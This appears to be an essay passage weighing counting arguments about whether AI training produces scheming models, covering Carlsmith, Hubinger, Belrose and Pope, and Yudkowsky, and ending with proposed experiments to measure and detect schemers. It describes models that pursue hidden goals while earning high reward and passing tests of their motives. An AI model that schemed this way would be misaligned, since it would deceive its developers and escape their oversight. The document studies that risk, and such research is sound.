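Belrose and Pope object that networks are not programs drawn one bit at a time, so a result about such programs may not transfer to them. Belrose pointed instead to the Gaussian process that approximates very wide random networks. Hubinger replied that he liked exactly this kind of count, but that such low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception. Belrose challenged him to produce such a count, saying she had never seen one. The two sides therefore largely agree about what to count, although nobody has done it.

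### The space of all possible minds

Some claims about AI goals use a much wider class than Carlsmith's high-reward models. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces these claims through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer in a 2008 essay. A claim that all these minds share some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has the property has as many chances to be true.

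This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a sufficiently intelligent mind is *bound* to be kind. It supports the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Gyges doesn't dispute that as a claim about what is possible, but the thesis doesn't show which goals are probable. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing we would find worthwhile. That may be true, but nobody proposes to generate the goal at random. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". That is a claim about training, and the size of the space of possible goals can't establish it.

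Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a random string of amino acids has a tiny chance, such as 1 in 10⁷⁷, of making a working protein, and conclude that evolution could not have found one. But evolution doesn't draw whole proteins at random. Suppose a protein needs one exact sequence of 100 amino acids, each of 20 kinds. Drawing whole sequences at random would take about 10¹³⁰ attempts. If each correct amino acid helps a little and selection keeps every improvement, changing one amino acid at a time takes only about 10,000 attempts. Working proteins also resemble one another. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could make one by modifying the other.

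According to Gyges, AI developers search in a similar way. They start from existing systems and human-written data, so they reach only a small and unusual part of the space. Gyges accepts that this part may contain dangerous minds, but denies that we can infer how many it contains from the size of the rest.

The comparison works well against anyone who treats training as a random draw, but less well against Carlsmith. Selection can find rare proteins because working proteins help an organism survive. Training selects for high reward, and a schemer earns high reward too. The protein example therefore shows that training can find rare models with high reward, which nobody in this dispute denies, but not that those models will have the goals the developers wanted.

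Yudkowsky and Soares also have a better argument than one based on a draw from all minds. On the website for their book, they say an AI would steer towards something other than what it was trained to steer towards because there are many ways to perform well in training. Like Carlsmith's argument, this one considers only models that perform well, but it still needs a measure of how often training produces each of them.

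### Does every measure give the same answer?

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. To count goals, we have to reduce complicated minds to a simpler space, much as a map flattens the Earth. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of friendly minds in the simpler space can be just as misleading. The post's author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but thinks we should give them less weight the further they are from how developers train AI.

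A commenter gave the best defence of counting in the discussion. The commenter argued that we may not know the right way to describe the space of minds, but minds that value human happiness fill only a tiny part of it under almost every description anyone can think of. To make them common, we would have to build very specific information about people into the measure. The commenter's example was every possible setting of the weights in a gigantic version of GPT-2. Some of these would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

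This is a serious reply to Bertrand. His three methods give different answers, but none makes a long chord more likely than a short one, so someone who trusted only those methods could accept that conclusion without choosing between them. Similarly, if every reasonable measure put the share of friendly minds below one in a million, we could be confident that the share was small without choosing one.

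The author called the defence a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness. To say that almost all measures agree, we need a measure on the measures, which leads to the regress that Shackel found with chords. The objection works against the "almost all" claim, but the commenter could avoid it by listing the reasonable measures and checking each one. It is harder to decide which measures belong on the list. The outcome distribution of an actual training recipe surely does, and because training is designed to add specific information about people, we can't assume that this distribution agrees with the others.

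The commenter seems to accept this. As a rough illustration, the same comments give a 1 in 10^9,999 chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly, about 20% for one built from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter made these numbers up on the spot, but they illustrate how little the original count can matter. A chance of 1 in 10^9,999 corresponds to about 33,000 bits of surprisal, which would fit in a text file of about 4,000 characters. Training data contain far more information than that, but nobody knows how much of it shapes the model's goals and how much only gives it information about people.

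The post's author also gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would presumably produce little more than a blob of brain, and only a tiny fraction would produce legs. Yet most known animals as clever as mice have legs, because evolution favoured legs. A selection process can therefore make a rare feature common. The author added that we don't know how hard it would be to design a process that does this for "doesn't kill us".

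Legs became common because they were useful. Dolphins are far more intelligent than mice, but their ancestors lost their hind legs after moving into the sea. Similarly, training would favor friendliness if unfriendly models earned less reward, but not if they earned just as much. Carlsmith's argument is about unfriendly models that earn just as much, so the example shows that selection could make friendliness common, but not that it will.

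### What would supply the missing parts

The table shows what each argument provides. It includes Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% because a confident low estimate needs the same support as a high one.

| Argument | Class of models | Measure | Link to training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count (Carlsmith) | Capable, goal-directed models with high reward | Each goal counts equally | Training picks in proportion to the count | None, and a similar count fails for overfitting |
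| Hazy count (Carlsmith) | The same | None stated | No known reason why training would avoid schemers | Personal judgement |
| Count of programs or weights (Hubinger) | Models that fit the training data | Each bit of the program is a coin toss, or each region counts by volume | Training favours simple functions | Experiments on small networks, none about goals |
| All possible minds (Yudkowsky) | Minds that a given number of bits can specify | Each description counts equally | None | Shows only what is possible |
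| Agreement between measures (2026 commenter) | Superintelligent networks | Any reasonable one | Needs a separate argument | Intuition about each measure |
| 0.1% or less (Belrose and Pope) | Future AI systems | None stated | Training works against schemers | Networks generalise and prefer functions that change little |

Repeated training would supply both the measure and the link, because the distribution of outcomes includes the optimiser's effect. A laboratory could fix a training recipe, train 100 models and count the schemers. If it could recognise every schemer and found none, it could put the rate below 3% with 95% confidence. But schemers behave well on tests of their motives. If the tests caught only one schemer in five, finding none would only put the rate below 15%.

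Researchers could estimate how often the tests work by building schemers on purpose and seeing how many the tests catch. These schemers might be easier to recognise than ones that arise by themselves, in which case the 15% would be too low. Tools that read a model's goals from its activations would help, since they would not depend on its behaviour, but Carlsmith assumes nobody has strong enough tools.

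With the largest models, 100 runs would cost too much, so researchers might try to answer Turner's question about volume instead. They could compare the local volume around a schemer they built with the volume around an ordinary model that earns the same reward, as Scherlis and Belrose did with poisoned image classifiers. They would also have to estimate how many separate regions of each kind there are and show that training large models is more likely to end in regions with more volume, neither of which is possible yet.

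Counts also leave out the path training takes. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith pointed out that two of his arguments don't rely on a count of finished models. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal because it happens to help with the model's tasks, and the model starts to scheme once it understands that it is in training. In the other, gradient descent turns an ordinary model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to raise its reward. This would require a series of small changes that each raise the reward, and Carlsmith is unsure whether such a series exists. If researchers could detect both long-term goals and situational awareness, they could check which appeared first in saved checkpoints.

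They could also test Carlsmith's suggestion that scheming lowers reward, by giving ordinary models and deliberately built schemers progressively less time to think about each task. If the schemers' rewards fell faster, developers could use time pressure in training to select against them. If both fell at the same rate, scheming's effect on reward would not lead training to favor the ordinary models, however many or few of them there are.
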